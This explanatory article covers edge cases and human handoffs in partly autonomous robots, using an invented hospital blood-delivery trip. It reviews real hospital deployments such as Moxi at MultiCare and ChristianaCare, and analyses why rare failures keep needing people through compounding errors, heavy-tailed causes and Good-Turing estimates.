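# Edge cases and human handoff in partly autonomous robots

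## What are partly autonomous robots, edge cases and handoffs?

A partly autonomous robot does a task alone most of the time and depends on people for the rest. Delivery carts in hospitals, picking arms in warehouses and driverless taxis can all work this way. When the robot meets a situation it cannot manage, a person elsewhere may answer a question or take control, or someone nearby may free it. An edge case is a rare or unforeseen situation that the robot cannot handle reliably by itself. A handoff is the transfer of a decision or of control from robot to person, or back. An intervention is any human act that the robot needs in order to continue, finish or stop safely, such as a porter pushing a stalled cart out of a doorway, whether or not the robot sent a request.

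Take a delivery robot, a wheeled cabinet with a locking drawer, that carries a blood sample from a ward on the third floor of a hospital to the laboratory on the first. The trip is invented but ordinary, and it has 20 steps:

1. Loading: a nurse puts the tube in the drawer.
2. Badge check: the robot reads the nurse's badge and locks the drawer.
3. Label scan: a reader in the drawer registers the tube and its destination.
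4. The robot backs out of its bay at the nurses' station.
5. It drives down the ward corridor.
6. It signals the automatic ward door and passes through.
7. It drives along the main corridor to the lifts.
8. It calls a lift by radio.
9. It waits for a car with enough room.
10. It drives in.
11. It rides down and registers the floor.
12. It drives out over the sill.
13. It finds its position on the map of the new floor.
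14. It drives along the lower corridor.
15. It crosses a junction where staff push beds and trolleys.
16. It signals the laboratory door and passes through.
17. It stops at the reception counter.
18. It alerts a technician.
19. It reads the technician's badge and opens the drawer.
20. Handover: the technician takes the tube, and the robot logs the delivery.

The nurse and the technician have planned tasks at the start and end, and these do not count as interventions. The design calls for no human help in between.

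### Autonomy for a task, in given conditions

ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, defines autonomy in its draft robotics vocabulary as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". By this definition, a robot's autonomy depends on the task. The delivery robot may need no help to travel along a corridor but be unable to put the tube into a rack. The surroundings matter as much as the task. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007), published by the US standards institute NIST, therefore uses the term "contextual autonomous capability" and measures it along three axes, including the environment and independence from people. In a 2013 list of seven myths, reproduced in the University of Colorado Boulder's *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman,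 Johnson and Woods put first the belief that autonomy has a single dimension. Another myth on the list is that full autonomy, once achieved, removes the need for people.

In driverless car engineering, a system's operational design domain is the set of operating conditions in which it is "specifically designed to function". *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, takes this definition from SAE, the engineering society whose document J3016 supplies much of the language of automated driving. The domain can include limits on place, time of day, environment and traffic. The idea is also used for machines that work off the road. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes guidance for earth-moving machines that covers dust, lighting and terrain, as well as what the machine is doing, such as reversing or starting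 up. For the delivery robot, the domain might be two mapped floors with dry, level surfaces, doors and lifts that accept radio signals, and wireless coverage along the whole route, between six in the morning and ten at night.

According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, a developer who draws such a boundary has to show that the vehicle operates safely inside it, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then either returns control to a human driver or brings itself to a state of minimum risk.

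Leaving the design domain and meeting an edge case are separate events. If builders close the lower corridor for a month, the robot is outside its domain, but after the first day the closure is neither rare nor unforeseen. An edge case can also occur well inside the domain. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) treat it as unavoidable that present-day robots will meet novel situations and combinations of tasks that nobody anticipated.

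Sources disagree about whether an edge case must be rare. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines one narrowly as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario" and calls a combination of such values a "corner case". Koopman draws on some 30 years of work on self-driving safety in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, and he counts anything under-represented in the training data (the recorded examples a system learns its behaviour from), however common it is in the world. His example is two scenes with the same ordinary objects, a stop sign and a person with a hand on its pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car waits for the person to cross and then goes. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round.

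Koopman's definition is useful to an engineer looking for gaps. But he counts every mistake by a car with working equipment as an edge case "by definition", so the term no longer distinguishes a strange situation from poor training. The wording "rare, or not foreseen" still covers most of what he wants, because a common object that developers forgot to include is one they did not foresee.

### Fault, error and failure

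"The robot failed" can refer to a broken part, a wrong entry in its memory or a sample that never arrived. The 2004 reference work *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes the three. A fault is the cause, such as a defect in a component or a program. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure later. A failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be, so that someone outside the system gets the wrong thing or nothing.

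Suppose the delivery robot's program treats the lift's first stop as its destination. This is a fault, which stays dormant as long as the lift runs straight from the third floor to the first. If the lift stops at the second floor to let a visitor in, the robot records that it is on the first floor, which is an error. The error has done no harm yet, and checking a marker on the wall at step 13 would correct it. Without that check, the robot drives to where the laboratory would be on the first floor and offers the tube at the wrong counter, which is a failure.

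Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never cause a failure. Others show up late. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects through many steps, describes early mistakes that stay hidden until a later contact with an object exposes them, while the robot appears competent at each step. For a hospital, the worst kind is a silent failure, which the robot neither detects nor reports. If somebody at the wrong counter takes the tube and the robot logs a delivery, only a person can discover the mistake.

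Avižienis and colleagues say that a system can do exactly what its specification demands and still fail, because the specification left something out. Edge cases often have this form. In many newer robots, the policy (the program that turns what the robot senses into actions) is a trained neural network, so the omission is in the training data.

Mean time between interventions is operating hours divided by the number of interventions. Availability is the share of scheduled time when the robot can work.

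### Four kinds of human help

People help robots in four main ways, which differ in how much control the helper takes and in what each requires of the robot.

A handoff transfers the least control when the helper only gives advice or approval and the robot keeps control of its own motion. When this help comes over a network, it is called remote assistance, and the helper is a remote operator, a person elsewhere whose job is to help robots. A nurse who taps "yes" on the robot's screen gives the same kind of help in person. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the driverless-taxi company Waymo says its staff answer specific requests from the car but do not watch it continuously, and the car's software may use or reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles. Advice works only if the robot can detect that it needs an answer, ask a question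 that a person can settle, wait without causing harm, and then carry out the answer by itself.

Even a small transfer of control can decide the outcome. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A robotaxi's software queried a remote assistant about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the robotaxi drove past a stopped bus whose red lights were on. Allowing the car to reject advice is weak protection here, because a car that can't determine the answer itself has little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

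In shared control, a person and a program steer the robot at the same time. ISO calls this semi-autonomous mode and notes that either side may override the other, such as when the person changes direction or the program prevents a collision. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes two ways to combine them. One divides the motion, so that the person positions a gripper while the robot sets its angle or the force of its grasp. The other blends both commands into one, most simply as a weighted average, u = αh + (1 − α)r, where h is the person's command, r is the program's, and α runs from 0 (the robot alone) to 1 (the person alone). The person may be a remote operator or a clinician at a console. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm as it inserts a needle into soft tissue.

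*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) points out that in shared control, the program can help avoid collisions only if its perception works. If a delivery robot's software mistakes a glass door for open space, the system will average a bad command with the operator's.

Teleoperation gives a remote operator direct, real-time control of the robot's motion. The robot needs cameras, working motors and a fast link, but it does not need to interpret the scene correctly, so teleoperation can rescue it from the glass door. The operator must instead build up situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening around the robot, what it means and what will happen next) from a screen. Network delay can also disrupt direct control, and according to *Trajectory Guidance* (2024), this has driven a long search for alternatives. One is to let the operator draw a path for the vehicle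 to follow. Sources disagree on whether this still counts as driving. *Trajectory Guidance* cites a proposal to class it as a form of remote driving, whereas Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, treat waypoints as assistance as long as the vehicle's own system does the lower-level driving. Their test is more practical for a hospital because it depends on whether the operator or the robot has to notice a child stepping into the path.

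Physical rescue needs an on-site helper, meaning someone near the robot, such as a nurse or porter, who helps it alongside other work. The helper might lift a wheel over a sill, pick up a dropped tube, or take the sample out and walk it to the laboratory. Even if the robot does nothing to help during the rescue, its design must let the helper approach it safely, stop its motors, release its brakes and open its drawer with the right badge. Afterwards the robot has to find its position again and resume from the correct step.

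### The safe stop

Help takes time to arrive. A safe stop is a state the robot can reach by itself and in which waiting for help does little harm. The delivery robot makes a safe stop by pulling over to the corridor wall with its drawer locked. A robot can also stop moving without being in a safe stop. ISO defines a "protective stop" as an interruption that halts motion and keeps the program's place for a restart, and a robot frozen across a fire door would meet that definition while blocking the exit.

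For road vehicles, the corresponding term is minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Brettin and colleagues warn that this condition can still be too dangerous to accept. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions such a stop can be unsafe.

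They also describe how getting remote help can leave a vehicle without a safe way to stop. A driverless car reaches a construction site outside its design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it in. Halfway through, the link degrades. The operator can no longer control the car, and the car's own system wasn't designed for these conditions, so neither can reliably stop it. They propose allowing teleoperation only where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the operator.

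Some tasks have stages at which a robot cannot safely stop. A robot holding a patient's weight halfway between bed and chair cannot wait there for help, and a needle left still in tissue that moves with each breath may do damage. A competent person has to be at hand before such a stage begins. The robot carrying the blood sample can park at the wall for a while without endangering anyone in the corridor, but it cannot stay there overnight, because some tests give wrong results if the blood stands too long.

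### Three steps that can go wrong

At step 14, two beds stand opposite each other in the lower corridor and leave a gap narrower than the robot's safety margin. The robot pulls over and sends a remote operator a picture, asking whether to wait or take a longer route. The operator only needs to give advice. If the operator instead decides that the gap is wide enough and drives the robot through it, the help becomes teleoperation, and the operator needs to see the infusion line hanging from one of the beds.

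There is no such choice at step 12. A front wheel drops into the slot between the lift and the landing, and the motors turn without moving the cabinet. A remote operator can see the problem but has no command that solves it, so the useful thing to do is phone a porter. The robot has no safe stop either, because while stuck it holds the doors open and keeps patients out of the lift.

The label scan at step 3 can fail without the robot detecting it. For example, a hurried nurse might load two tubes at step 1, and the reader might register only one. The robot still drives to the counter, opens its drawer and logs a complete delivery. It doesn't request help, because its program treats every reading as normal. Whoever notices the error first becomes the helper, either the technician who finds an unlisted tube or the nurse who wonders that evening where the second result is.

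## What has happened when robots were put to work in hospitals?

Delivery robots have worked in hospitals for about two decades. Some hospitals have kept them and others have sent them back. Makers and hospitals usually publish the number of deliveries but seldom how often people had to intervene, so it is hard to learn how well the robots managed alone. One research team that did count interventions found that its robot, which patrolled a Spanish ward, needed staff to clear its path about once every hour and a half.

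### MultiCare's trial of Moxi

In January 2023, MultiCare, which runs 13 hospitals in Washington State, began a three-month trial of four robots at its Deaconess Hospital in Spokane. The robot, Moxi, is a 300-pound wheeled cabinet about five feet tall, with locking drawers and one arm that can press lift buttons and the plates that open doors. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, charges hospitals a recurring fee for it. June Altaras, MultiCare's chief nursing officer, told the radio station KUOW that nurses were spending an average of 70 minutes of each 12-hour shift on errands that did not need a person.

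The first results looked good. According to The Suburban Times' *MultiCare welcomes Moxi the robot at Puget Sound area hospitals* (2023), the four robots made 9,955 deliveries in 6,162 hours between 26 January and 15 May, or about 23 deliveries per robot per day. MultiCare extended the programme, which at its peak had 14 robots in five hospitals. The design allowed for remote operators from the start. Elevator World's *Hospital Robots Launched in Washington State* describes a camera that shows a support team the robot's view in real time so they can troubleshoot. MultiCare's totals do not include how often the team stepped in.

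Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* (June 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup, first encountered the robot in the summer of 2023. She said that it often got lost in corridors, called for help with lift buttons, and rolled back and forth in front of the lifts because it could not determine which one to take. If something blocked its charging spot, it turned in circles. Eventually a handler had to accompany it. At Tacoma General, another MultiCare hospital, a nurse said the robot followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner, so she had to ride up to the robot's floor before she could get out.

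The trouble between floors mattered most for blood samples. Lapkin and her colleagues would not send them with the robot because they thought the samples might reach the laboratory too late to use. Staff would then have had to discard them and draw blood again, delaying care for patients in critical condition. Proof News does not report how many samples, if any, were spoiled. But a few late deliveries can be enough to make a nurse stop trusting the robot with urgent ones, and without urgent work it had little to do. Another Good Samaritan nurse said they used Moxi most often to send candy to other floors.

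Both hospitals also had pneumatic tubes, a technology at least 150 years old that uses air pressure to push small capsules between fixed stations. Lapkin saw no point in a robot that did the same job. Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's co-founder and chief executive, replied that tubes carry small, urgent items between two fixed points, whereas Moxi takes bulkier loads and can make several stops. The distinction is fair, but a blood sample is a small, urgent item, and a tube can deliver it without having to open doors or wait for a lift. MultiCare nevertheless used its Deaconess robots to carry laboratory specimens from the beginning. The case for a robot looks better for equipment and bulky supplies than for specimens, which the launch publicity put first.

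Good Samaritan gave up its robots in July 2024. Tacoma General followed in August 2025, when its managers told staff by email that use of the robots "was not extensive". Administrators also said that the robots made no financial sense, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*. A rough calculation makes this plausible. Serve Robotics, which bought Diligent for $29 million in January 2026, expects revenue of $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital. If an hour of a nurse's time costs $60 (an assumed figure), a hospital paying the lower amount breaks even only if the robots save about nine hours of nurses' time a day, plus the time of anyone who walks with them.

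The nurses' union marked the end of Moxi's use at MultiCare with a mock obituary. Nodell (2026) wrote in *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot* that the robots needed an escort between floors and so never saved a meaningful amount of time. Diligent, the robot's maker, and MultiCare, the hospital group, gave more favorable accounts. Thomaz of Diligent said that MultiCare was an important early partner that helped the company "refine elevator integration", that Diligent kept engineers on site for an extended period, and that it would welcome a chance to return with its next robot. Scott Thompson, MultiCare's spokesman, said that the group had learned what worked well and what needed adjusting.

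Some of the evidence against Moxi is weak. Stephanie Jesso, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, looked at posts on the web forum Reddit and found that all 19 users who claimed direct experience of the robot felt negatively about it. These users chose to post, nobody checked where they worked, and a nurse who finds the robot mildly useful has little reason to write about it. The result therefore doesn't show how common dissatisfaction is among nurses.

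The nurses' accounts are stronger, but they come from a handful of people, some of them anonymous. The robots also arrived at Good Samaritan in the middle of contract negotiations. Ruth Gelbach, a nurse there, said that staff had asked for extra nurses to cover their breaks, and that the robot made it look as if managers would spend money on machines but not on staff. People in that position have a reason to dislike a robot however well it works. The complaint about escorts is better supported than the rest, because a nurse told Seattle Met (2023) during the trial's first year that Moxi got stuck in doorways and frequently needed a human handler. Thomaz also conceded in reply that the lifts needed work.

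### What the maker's totals leave out

By its own count, Diligent has placed nearly 100 Moxi robots in more than 25 hospital systems since 2019, and they have completed over 1.3 million tasks. Demaitre (2024), in *Moxi reaches milestone of 100,000 autonomous elevator rides in hospitals*, reported that the robots had taken 110,000 autonomous lift rides by November 2024 and were adding more than 20,000 "fully autonomous" rides a month.

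The company's figures and the nurses' accounts can both be accurate, because a total of successful rides leaves out the failures. If the robots completed 20,000 rides in a month, their success rate would be 99 per cent if they failed at another 200 and 80 per cent if they failed at another 5,000, and the company could make the same announcement in either case. The total also leaves out what happened after a failure, such as whether a remote operator fixed the problem or a passing nurse had to come over and press the button. The count of tasks has the same gaps, and it presumably includes deliveries of candy as well as samples that arrived an hour late.

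A fleet could also do well nationally but badly in Puyallup, because hospital buildings differ. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, told Proof News that many hospitals are patchworks of buildings joined by long hallways, lifts and stairs, and that robots have to work harder in them. Diligent announced its lift rides four months after Good Samaritan had given up the robot, so the lift software may have improved since the events that Lapkin describes. Tacoma General kept its robots for another nine months, but the nurses' complaints include too few dates to show whether the lifts were still a problem there by the end.

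Not every hospital shared MultiCare's experience. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had used Moxi, and five confirmed that they were still running it. The other nine didn't reply, so it's unclear whether they still use it.

ChristianaCare, a US health system that tried Moxi at its Newark Campus, has published more about the robot than most customers have. Its report on the three-year pilot, *Charting Nurse-led Innovation* (2025), says that three robots made more than 48,600 deliveries, travelled 8,300 miles and ran for 32,100 hours from April 2022 to August 2025. Deliveries "often needed some level of human support". The robots could handle routes on a single floor, but they often required a "clinical robot associate", a person whose job was to help them through difficult stretches. Early publicity was more confident, with HFM Magazine's *Moxi the cobot lends nurses a helping hand* saying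 that the "cobots", or collaborative robots, perform tasks "without human involvement".

The robots worked at a similar pace in both hospital groups, making about 1.5 deliveries an hour at ChristianaCare and 1.6 at Deaconess. A reader could not tell from deliveries and hours alone that ChristianaCare employed associates to help its robots, and its headline totals do not include how often the associates stepped in. Nurses on the research team observed 89 deliveries, but these were under 0.2 per cent of the total, and the nurses were doing a qualitative study of how staff used and perceived the robots.

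The building was difficult for robots, with nine floors, 43 lift bays and more than 2,000 doors. ChristianaCare put up special codes for the robots to scan at automatic doors, and connected them to its lifts and patient records. It had proposed six robots to work with more than 400 nurses on 11 units, but ran only three. Nurses received deliveries more often than they requested them, and the pharmacy and other support teams benefited more than the nurses did. When the grant ended, the hospital kept two robots for equipment and pharmacy runs. This was a better result than MultiCare's because the robots had predictable errands and someone other than the nurses rescued them.

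### Help that nobody planned for

At MultiCare, nurses became on-site helpers, though no one had put that work in their schedules. Laurel Riek, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of California San Diego, told Proof News that staff tend to end up babysitting the robot, charging its batteries or freeing it when it gets stuck. Older studies also found that robots shifted work onto staff, sometimes even when the robots did their own tasks well.

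Aethon's TUG robot carries a medication cart. Pharmacy staff load it and enter the stops, and nurses unload it on the ward. Teng, Ding and See (2022), in *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, summarise a 2011 study by Summerfield and colleagues of the TUG in intensive care. The mean time from receipt of an order to its exit from the pharmacy fell from 73.9 to 52 minutes. Technicians saved 7.2 hours of delivery time, and the hospital could expect to save about $14,100 a year. Nurses rated the robot well for reliability but were unhappy that they now had to sort and store the medicines, which the technicians had done before. Some of the technicians' time savings therefore came from work that had shifted to the nurses.

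The study compared one hospital before and after the robot arrived, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The mean time for printing labels also fell, from 13.1 to 7.4 minutes, although the robot did not print them. Other changes in the pharmacy may therefore have produced part of the improvement. Teng and colleagues mention downtime from power supply and cart faults but do not give the number of interventions. They also note that the pharmacy did not use the robot for controlled drugs or for "stat" doses, which patients need immediately. At Good Samaritan, Lapkin and her colleagues made much the same decision about blood, but nobody had planned it in advance.

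Whether staff can absorb the extra work depends on the ward. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, visited a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot intermittently over 15 months and compared its medical wards with its post-partum wards, where mothers stay after giving birth. The post-partum staff fitted the robot into their work. Staff on the medical wards could not tolerate its interruptions and resisted using it, and clutter and traffic got in its way. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, traces part of the difference to staffing. The post-partum ward had fewer emergencies, and a maintenance worker was always there to load linen onto the robot. Ethnography of this kind can explain a breakdown, but it does not measure how often people have to intervene.

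Even a successful robot delivery can require a lot of human work. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (Valner, Masnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, where a robot carried blood samples from the intensive care unit to the laboratory. The trip was much like that of the invented delivery robot, but without the lift. The two doors on the route did not accept radio commands, so the team built motorised devices that swiped a key card at one door and waved a sheet of plastic in front of the sensor at the other. The devices ran out of power, and the exposed card was a security risk. A nurse loaded the samples by hand, and laboratory staff had to leave the laboratory to collect them.

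The robot reached the laboratory, steering round people in a busy hallway, and Valner and colleagues present this as a demonstration of feasibility. They describe one full run in detail but do not report how many runs needed help. They acknowledge several limitations, including that the system could not recognise when a hallway was congested and wait somewhere safe until it cleared.

### What researchers have measured instead

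Most of the research concerns what hospital staff think of robots. For *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024) screened 501 articles and kept 40 that dealt with hospital employees' experiences and views. The most common methods were interviews, questionnaires and observation, and more than a quarter of the 40 were reviews or position papers. The team identified 14 themes, made up of seven barriers and seven facilitators, and concluded that organisational issues underlie most of the barriers.

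This fits the TUG and the post-partum ward, but the method favours it, because a nurse can describe how a robot disrupts her round far more easily than she can explain why its software sent it to the wrong lift. The review is a qualitative synthesis and doesn't count interventions, so it can't show how much of the trouble would disappear if the robots got stuck less often.

The American Nurses Association's pilots of Moxi at three Texas hospitals have a similar limit and a closer tie to the maker, because the association worked with Diligent itself. Tietze and McBride (2020), in *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice*, visited the sites and collected comments from nurses, other staff and managers. They found efficient supply delivery, better productivity, more time with patients and a positive emotional response, and judged robots well suited to repetitive, low-risk tasks. Their key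 findings do not include an intervention count. Deliveries at one site grew significantly over four weeks, but that is only about long enough for staff to learn to use a robot, so it does not show whether they would still want it after two years.

*Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) recounts those results alongside another pilot, in which Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than before, though the earlier speed was based on anecdotal evidence from staff. For the paper's own study, an engineer followed nurses at a large academic hospital in New England for 53 hours over 16 sessions, in the emergency department, intensive care, the surgical recovery area and a general ward.

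The team had meant to study how nurses used robots as well as what got in the way, but they saw so few robots in use that they focused on the barriers. They listed 78 of these under 20 themes. Many are everyday problems, such as shared equipment that staff do not always return, patients who behave unpredictably, and machines whose pace may not match the nurse's. With so few robots on the wards, the study could not measure how often they need an intervention, but it helps explain why a robot that works in an empty test corridor may struggle on a ward where equipment is often moved. Georgadarellis and colleagues conclude that robots currently suit background roles best.

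The scarcity was not limited to New England. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues, 2023) identified 39 systems through a literature search last updated in January 2022. It classed only 16 per cent as in use and the rest as still in development or testing. More hospitals have taken on delivery robots since then, so the share is probably out of date.

### A deployment that counted interventions

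*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes a robot that patrolled a ward in Badalona, Spain, for mostly elderly patients recovering from orthopaedic operations. It drove from room to room, looked for patients who had fallen or got out of bed, and sent alerts to staff phones. Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part. The robot ran for five weeks, stopped for three because of a hardware repair and a holiday, and then ran for two more. In that time it worked for 327.8 hours, covered 78.2 kilometres and made 641 patrols.

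It also raised 225 navigation alarms. Each meant the robot had failed to recover by itself and needed someone to move an obstacle. If that did not help, staff were supposed to press the emergency button, which released the motors, and push the robot back to its dock. They pressed the button 45 times, very rarely for an emergency, and restarted the whole system 36 times.

Dividing the hours by the navigation alarms gives a mean of about 87 minutes between interventions, or one alarm every 350 metres. Adding the button presses and restarts lowers the mean to about 64 minutes, though this counts some incidents twice, because a press could follow an alarm. The Deaconess robots each ran for about 14 hours a day. At the Badalona alarm rate, a robot running that long would need its path cleared about ten times a day. Moxi is a different machine with a different job, so this is not an estimate of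 its reliability, but it suggests how many interventions a delivery total could leave out.

Gebellí and Ros take the hours of operation as a sign that the robot was robust enough for long-term autonomous use. That reading is generous given one alarm for every three patrols, though the failures were more common in the first weeks, which partly supports it. PAL Robotics, a robot manufacturer, is one of the two institutions behind the paper and deserves credit for publishing the numbers.

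The intervention count also leaves out the robot's most serious weakness, which was detecting falls. All 14 of its fall alarms were false, and three patients fell during the study while the robot was idle or in another room. One staff member lay down on the floor to test it and lost confidence when it failed to detect her. A robot that drives past someone on the floor can continue its patrol without help, so this kind of failure doesn't raise the intervention count and, if anything, makes the robot look more independent.

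### The errands of late 2026

Hospitals are still adding delivery robots, mostly for the kinds of errands Moxi ran at MultiCare. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses Relay Robotics machines to carry specimens, medicines and equipment, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Hancock Health in Indiana has extended its use of Arrive AI's specimen-carrying robots to an outpatient facility. A medical assistant at its cancer centre used to walk to the laboratory 10 to 15 times a day, which took at least 90 minutes.

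Hospital robots have more recently begun to move empty beds. NEURA Robotics launched a healthcare unit on 30 September 2026 with a robot for this job, which it leases for a fixed monthly fee. NEURA expects each robot to free over 1,300 hours of staff time a year for patients, or about three and a half hours a day. This is the seller's forecast, and the hours staff spend rescuing the robot would have to be subtracted from it.

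The bed robot does not move beds with patients in them. MultiCare similarly kept Moxi out of patients' rooms and out of direct contact with patients, as The Spokesman-Review's *Deaconess rolls out nurse robots amid staff shortages* also reported. Such limits keep the robot away from the people it could hurt most easily. They also mean that, for each delivery, a nurse has to come out to the robot, open the drawer and carry the medicine the last few metres to the bedside.

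## Why do rare cases keep needing people?

A hospital delivery is a long series of easy steps, and a robot that seldom fails at any one of them can still need a person every day. Fixing the common failures leaves many rare ones. Hospitals also keep changing, and their architects designed them for people with hands and badges. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) distinguishes a robot's capability, which is what it can do in a demonstration, from how reliably it performs in use. Agia attributes the gap to compounding errors, open-ended variability and distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in a policy's training data and those it encounters in use.

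### Small errors over a long trip

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, steps fail independently, and the robot gets no second attempt, the whole trip succeeds with probability pⁿ. For the 20-step blood delivery, a success rate of 99.5 per cent per step gives 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent, and 99.9 per cent per step gives about 98 per cent. These rates are invented, but at the Deaconess robots' pace of about 23 deliveries a day, the less reliable robot would fail about twice a day and the more reliable one about once every two days. To fail on only one trip in 100, a robot would need a success rate of 99.95 per cent per step.

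Because the formula assumes that steps fail independently, it can underestimate or overestimate how many trips the robot completes. If the wireless network goes down, the robot can't signal the ward door, call the lift or signal the laboratory door. All three failures ruin only one trip, so the robot completes more trips than the formula predicts from the same step success rates. The formula overestimates completed trips when an imprecise step makes the next one harder. A robot that leaves the lift at an angle may struggle to find its position on the new floor, and engineers who tested that step from a well-aligned start will have overestimated its success rate. Learned policies are prone to this problem because a small deviation can put the robot in a position that its training examples did not cover, where it is likely to deviate further.

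Retries can make the trip much more likely to succeed. Suppose the robot detects every failed step and tries it once more, with the same independent 99.5 per cent chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 40,000 times, and the trip succeeds 99.95 per cent of the time. Rescanning a smudged label might come close to this, but rescanning a torn one won't, because the tear is still there. The robot also can't retry a failed step that it has wrongly registered as complete, and it can't undo a dropped tube.

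In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) measured how often policies recover from failures without help. They ran four policies on a cheap tabletop arm, with tasks such as packing snacks into a box, and gave each policy 20 trials per task. Three were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motion and were pretrained on large general datasets. The fourth, ACT, had no such pretraining and served as the baseline. The best model, π0.5, recovered from 8 of 26 failures (31 per cent), and ACT from 2 of 31 (6 per cent).

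If the delivery robot could repair 31 per cent of its failures at 99.5 per cent per step, its trips would succeed 93 per cent of the time instead of 90. A tabletop arm is a poor guide to a delivery cart, so this only illustrates how much less a realistic retry might achieve than a perfect one. The failed trials suggest why. In 91 per cent of π0.5's failures, the arm repeated actions without making progress. In 46 per cent, it carried on as if an earlier action had worked, for example by trying to move an object that it had not grasped. (Yu and Qiu write that they gave each failed trial a single label, but these shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so many trials must have had several.)

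### Many causes, each of them rare

Engineers usually improve a robot by finding the causes of its failures and fixing them. How well this works depends on how the failures are distributed among causes. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than an exponential curve. Applied to failures, the term means that causes that are each very rare together account for a large share of the total.

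A delivery fleet might have ten common causes of failure, each of which stops one trip in 1,000, and 10,000 rare causes, each of which stops one trip in a million. Each group stops one trip in 100, so people have to intervene on one trip in 50. Fixing all ten common causes would halve the interventions. Each rare cause accounts for one ten-thousandth of the remaining interventions, so a team that fixed one a day would need about 27 years to eliminate them all.

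The team would also have to wait for the failures to happen. At its peak of 14 robots, and at the Deaconess pace, MultiCare's fleet would make about 320 trips a day. It would run into any particular rare cause only about once every eight and a half years, but into one or another of them about three times a day.

Philip Koopman makes a "heavy tail" argument about self-driving cars. If surprises come from a very large number of different situations, each of them rare, a company can't reach acceptable safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them, because the surprise it has just fixed was unlikely to return and the next one will be different. Koopman concludes that a vehicle must also be able to detect when a situation is new to it, so that it can stay safe anyway.

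An intervention log gives a rough estimate of how often new kinds of cases will come up. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next observation is of a new type at n₁/N, where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If a hospital has logged 200 interventions, and 30 of them have a cause that appears only once, the next intervention has about a 30/200, or 15 per cent, chance of having a new cause.

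This works because the next intervention relates to the existing log much as a randomly chosen entry relates to the other 199. The chosen entry's cause is missing from the others exactly when the entry is one of the 30 whose causes appear only once, which happens 15 per cent of the time.

The estimate assumes that interventions are independent and that the probability of each cause stays fixed. A week of building work breaks this assumption, since it can fill the log with one cause that then disappears. Staff also have to label causes consistently. If they label every lift problem "lift trouble", nearly everything looks familiar, but if they use a separate label for each lift and each kind of trouble, nearly everything looks new. The log must also include every intervention, and it always misses silent failures. Even if all these conditions hold, 200 entries give only a rough estimate of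 how likely the next cause is to be new, and that estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the cause will be.

Even if engineers fixed every cause in that log perfectly and broke nothing else, about 15 per cent of the interventions would remain. More logging lowers this figure slowly when the tail of rare causes is heavy. In the imagined fleet, the chance that the next intervention has a new cause is about 50 per cent after 200 interventions, or one month with 14 robots, and still about 45 per cent after 2,000 interventions, or ten months.

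### Buildings made for people

Many of the problems that stop hospital robots are common. Guo and Shi (2026), in *Autonomous Wheelchairs Deployment in Healthcare Facilities*, list robots stalled at doors with access control, robots unable to call a lift, unclear right of way in crowded corridors, and robots that lose their position on long indoor routes until a caregiver resets them. Few lifts let robots send them commands, partly because of building policy and compliance rules. Doors may push, pull or close on a spring, and secure areas require a badge, which has no standard equivalent for robots. Guo and Shi argue that developers should treat these problems as normal conditions of an institution rather than as edge cases. They would judge a wheelchair by whether it moves patients with limited and predictable help from caregivers.

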